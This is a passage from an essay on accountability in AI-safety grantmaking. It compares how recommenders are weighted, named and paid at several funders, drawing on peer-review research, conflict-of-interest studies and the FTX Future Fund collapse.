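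None of these people had the best reason for delegating, which is that somebody else knows more. The second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game had no expertise and wanted the same thing as the first. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about why donors use recommenders. But a donor who expects criticism for a controversial grant has the same incentive to delegate as the first player, and a recommender and a fund may each assume that the other has checked for possible harm.

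### Who made the decision

The three ways of weighting recommenders leave very different records. Under equal weighting, P beat Q by 13 total points to 12. Ana scored P five points above Q, Ben scored P three points above Q, and Cho scored Q seven points above P. If either Ana or Ben had left the panel, Q would have won, so both were decisive. But a reader who sees only the averages, 4.33 and 4.0, can't tell that Cho disagreed or who outvoted Cho.

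NIH makes it impossible to trace a grant back to individual reviewers' votes. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013) explains that the agency's review committees have 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Members vote anonymously, and the average of their votes becomes the application's score. NIH destroys the individual scores after the meeting.

People do look for the decisive person if the record allows it. *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which five people voted one after another for a fair or an unfair split of money, and the majority won. Recipients who saw the whole sequence mostly punished people who had voted for the unfair split. They were harsher when the vote could still affect the result, and harshest towards whoever cast the deciding third vote for the unfair split. They didn't blame the person who had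 started the unfair majority any more than the others. Praise for fair results followed the same pattern. Some voters seemed to anticipate this and left unkind decisions to later voters.

With performance weighting, Cho can explain the 9 for Q, but somebody else has to explain why Cho's opinion counted for 60%. The analyst who chose the calibration questions and the cutoff should have to answer for those choices, since both can change Cho's weight a lot. A funder who points to the formula may still be blamed, if people treat it like Bartling and Fischbacher's die. An AI recommender can give reasons and answer questions, but cutting its budget doesn't punish anyone, so the person who chose it has to face the consequences.

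Delegation leaves the best record because every dollar passes through a named recommender's budget. In the version of the running example where Cho convinces Ben to rate Q at 7, the money goes as follows.

| Recommender | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $76,900 | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $66,700 | $10,300 |
| Cho | $0 | $33,300 | $12,800 |

A funder with several donors can extend the table to show each donor's share. For instance, a donor who supplied a quarter of Ben's budget paid for about $16,700 of Q through Ben.

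But the table leaves out recommenders' influence on each other. It makes Ben responsible for two-thirds of Q's grant, although Ben gave Q only a 2 before talking to Cho. Without that conversation, Q would have received $46,200, all from Cho, so Cho's argument brought Q another $53,800. The fund could see this influence by keeping everyone's curves from before and after the discussion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publish both versions of their own inputs, as long as they respect applicants' privacy and don't name anonymous colleagues.

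### Names, vetoes and fees

Real funders have made quite different choices about what to reveal and who can stop a grant.

| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Manifund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders' names | 9 of 12 public | all public | visible to participants, but pseudonyms allowed |
| Reasons for grants | each recommender may publish their own | public for every grant | each recommender chooses who can read them |
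| Power to stop a grant | funder can adjust the final amounts | Manifund can veto it | nobody can block another funder's grant |

The anonymity of three SFF recommenders matters more because SFF publishes amounts by track, not by person. The AI & Democracy Foundation's $195,000 came entirely from the Fairness Track, whose three recommenders are all publicly named. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the Freedom Track, where one of the three recommenders is anonymous. The public can't tell how much of that $1,002,000, if any, the anonymous recommender was behind.

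Jaan Tallinn can presumably reject a grant that the process recommends, and he may also make grants that it didn't endorse, so he bears some responsibility for the whole list. Manifund similarly says it will strongly defer to its regrantors but reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason. If it lets a bad grant through, it has to explain why it didn't use that veto.

Lightcone Commons has no veto, so that funders who strongly disagree can use the same platform. It can refuse to process a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly. Funders who give individuals budgets for immediate grants can review each grant, have Lightcone Commons' staff go through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible.

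Recommenders on Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%, with lower fees for large funders. A recommender who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The fee makes it easier for good people to spend weeks reading applications, but it is the same whether the grants succeed or fail. Recommenders also earn more if they persuade funders to give more, even when the remaining proposals are weak. Their only penalty for bad grants is the risk of directing less money in future.

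Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers. Manifund wrote in the comments on its launch announcement that an earlier programme had paid its regrantors, and that it suspected this had created bad incentives and looked bad. Volunteers have no fee to protect, but they also lose less if Manifund drops them.

### Secrecy and candour

The best argument for keeping recommenders anonymous is that they have to say unpleasant things about people they know. Alignment research is a small field, so a recommender may be reviewing a friend, or someone who will decide next year whether to hire them. Recommenders whose names appear next to a harsh judgement may soften it or stay silent. If recommenders were named, applicants would also know whom to lobby.

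Applicants have their own reasons for wanting privacy. One commenter on Manifund's announcement thought that a grant for medical expenses should eventually be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that publicity exposes people with unusual names more, because a search for their name finds the grant more easily. Manifund tells people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders. This protects the applicants, but the most sensitive grants are then made by funders that disclose less to the public.

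Manifund argues that publicity brings useful feedback, makes regrantors accountable and lets them build a track record. In the same comments, a critic objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to a founder's partner, who appeared to have little relevant experience. The founder replied that the charity's advisers had known about the conflict when he hired her, and that he and she both had budgets so they could learn what it was like to use the site. He invited readers to judge the two grants she had made. The critic found this explanation somewhat reassuring but had no power over the budget, which only Manifund and its donors could have changed.

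NIH makes its reviewers' names public but keeps their individual votes secret. Under the 2008 rules in NIH's *Peer Review Process*, it posted the names of a committee's members 30 days before each meeting, and an official recorded and managed their conflicts of interest.

An alignment funder could do the same but keep the individual scores in a private file. Recommenders who are anonymous to the public can still be accountable to a funder who knows their names, reads their reasons and controls their budgets. If the funder destroys the scores, nobody can use them to question the recommenders or improve the weights.

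### Conflicts of interest

Recusing the recommender is the obvious way to deal with a conflict of interest, but it often excludes the people who know the most about a project. Li tried to measure both the bias and the knowledge that come with such connections, using almost 100,000 NIH applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

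It's hard to separate favouritism from quality, because better scientists get more citations. Li therefore compared applicants who were evaluated in the same meeting and cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have similar scientific qualifications to temporary ones but more influence. She could also estimate the quality of rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the research when they applied and published it anyway.

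Each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But the committees were also better at recognising good work by these applicants. The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger if at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li estimated that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of the research NIH funded by 2–3%, as measured by publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), is slightly more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

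The direction of the bias may depend on the setting. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own field. Perhaps reviewers favour people they know, but are more critical of work in their own field when they can't tell whose it is.

A gain of 2–3% also leaves out some harms. Citations after a grant can't measure the work of people who never applied, and in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that a clubby field puts off newcomers, such as minority students or people at rural institutions. Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* reports Li's related concern that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into research and applications.

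In a small panel, recusal can easily change the result. If Ana withdraws from judging P because she once worked with its team, P's average falls from 4.33 to 3.5 and the money goes to Q. The funder could instead keep Ana's score and discount it for favouritism. P stays ahead of Q only if the discount is less than one point, so the funder has to guess Ana's bias quite precisely.

Li studied reviewers who worked on topics similar to the applicants', so her results don't show that funders should tolerate closer ties. A recommender whose salary depends on the applicant has much more to gain from the grant. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects but says it examines those grants more closely. A better rule would let the regrantor explain the project and have somebody else decide. The decision could still draw on what the regrantor knows, and most of the temptation to favor the project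 would be removed.

### When the donor fails

The donor is missing from the first column of the table about Q because nobody further down the chain can demand an explanation from the donor. The collapse of FTX showed how much this can matter. FTX's Future Fund had pioneered the kind of regranting that Manifund later adopted. According to Manifund, the fund gave away about $100 million in six months and had found regranting very promising for discovering new people and projects.

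When FTX collapsed, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX's bankruptcy managers later tried to recover money that the fund had already given away. A researcher who had left a job because of a promised grant might never receive it, and one who had already received the money might have to return it. Even regrantors who had chosen their grantees well couldn't keep their promises, because the money wasn't theirs.

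Careful weighting of recommenders doesn't protect grantees from losing promised funding. Grantees are safer when the fund receives the money before anyone promises it to them. In Manifund's programme, donors first pay a charity and then divide the money between regrantors. Budgets that exist only in a spreadsheet, like those of SFF's Speculators, depend on the donor still being able and willing to pay. Lightcone Commons bans funders who don't pay, which may deter them from changing their minds but wouldn't deter a funder who has gone bankrupt. None of these rules would stop a bankruptcy court from reclaiming stolen money.

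### Punishing failure or judging the reasoning

A funder who cuts the budgets of recommenders with failed grants will get fewer failures but may also miss good research. Suppose a safe project has a 90% chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds, while an ambitious one has a 10% chance and is worth 20. The ambitious project is worth more than twice as much on average. But if the funder drops anyone with fewer than five successes in ten grants, a recommender who picks only safe projects is almost certain to stay, while one who picks only ambitious projects has a 0.2% chance of staying.

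Punishment also encourages imitation. If Cho funds Q alone and it fails, Ana and Ben can point to their scores of 1 and 2 as proof that Cho should have known better. If all three back P and it fails, each can say that everybody made the same mistake. Cho is therefore safer funding P, even with strong reasons to prefer Q.

People find it hard to ignore results when they assign blame. In the version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game with a die, first players who delegated lost 2.98 points to punishment if the die landed on the unfair split and 0.56 if it landed on the fair one, even though they had made the same decision and everyone knew the odds.

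The alternative is to judge how recommenders reached their decisions, much as the medical tribunals Bovens describes ask whether a doctor met professional standards. A funder can do this within weeks and often learns more from each grant than it would from the outcome. Suppose careful recommenders speak to someone outside the applicant's circle before 90% of their grants, and careless ones before 30%. Finding one grant without such a conversation divides the odds that the recommender is careful rather than careless by seven. If 90% of careful recommenders' ambitious grants fail and 95% of careless ones' do, a failure lowers those odds by only about 5%.

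But a careful recommender can have bad judgement. Alignment grantmaking has no agreed professional standards, so the funder has to invent a checklist, and recommenders who know what is on it can satisfy it without thinking any harder. Recommenders who write well will seem to have better judgement than they do. And a reviewer who shares Cho's mistaken assumptions will find Cho's reasoning convincing.

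It helps if recommenders write down their reasons before the money goes out, including whom they consulted and what might go wrong, so the funder can compare those notes with what happens later. If Ben had written in his notes on Q that developers might train models to evade the detector, and had explained why the benefits seemed worth that risk, the failure would be weaker evidence against him. If Dee had raised this danger and Ben had left it out, the funder would have good reason to cut Ben's budget, even if Q had turned out well.
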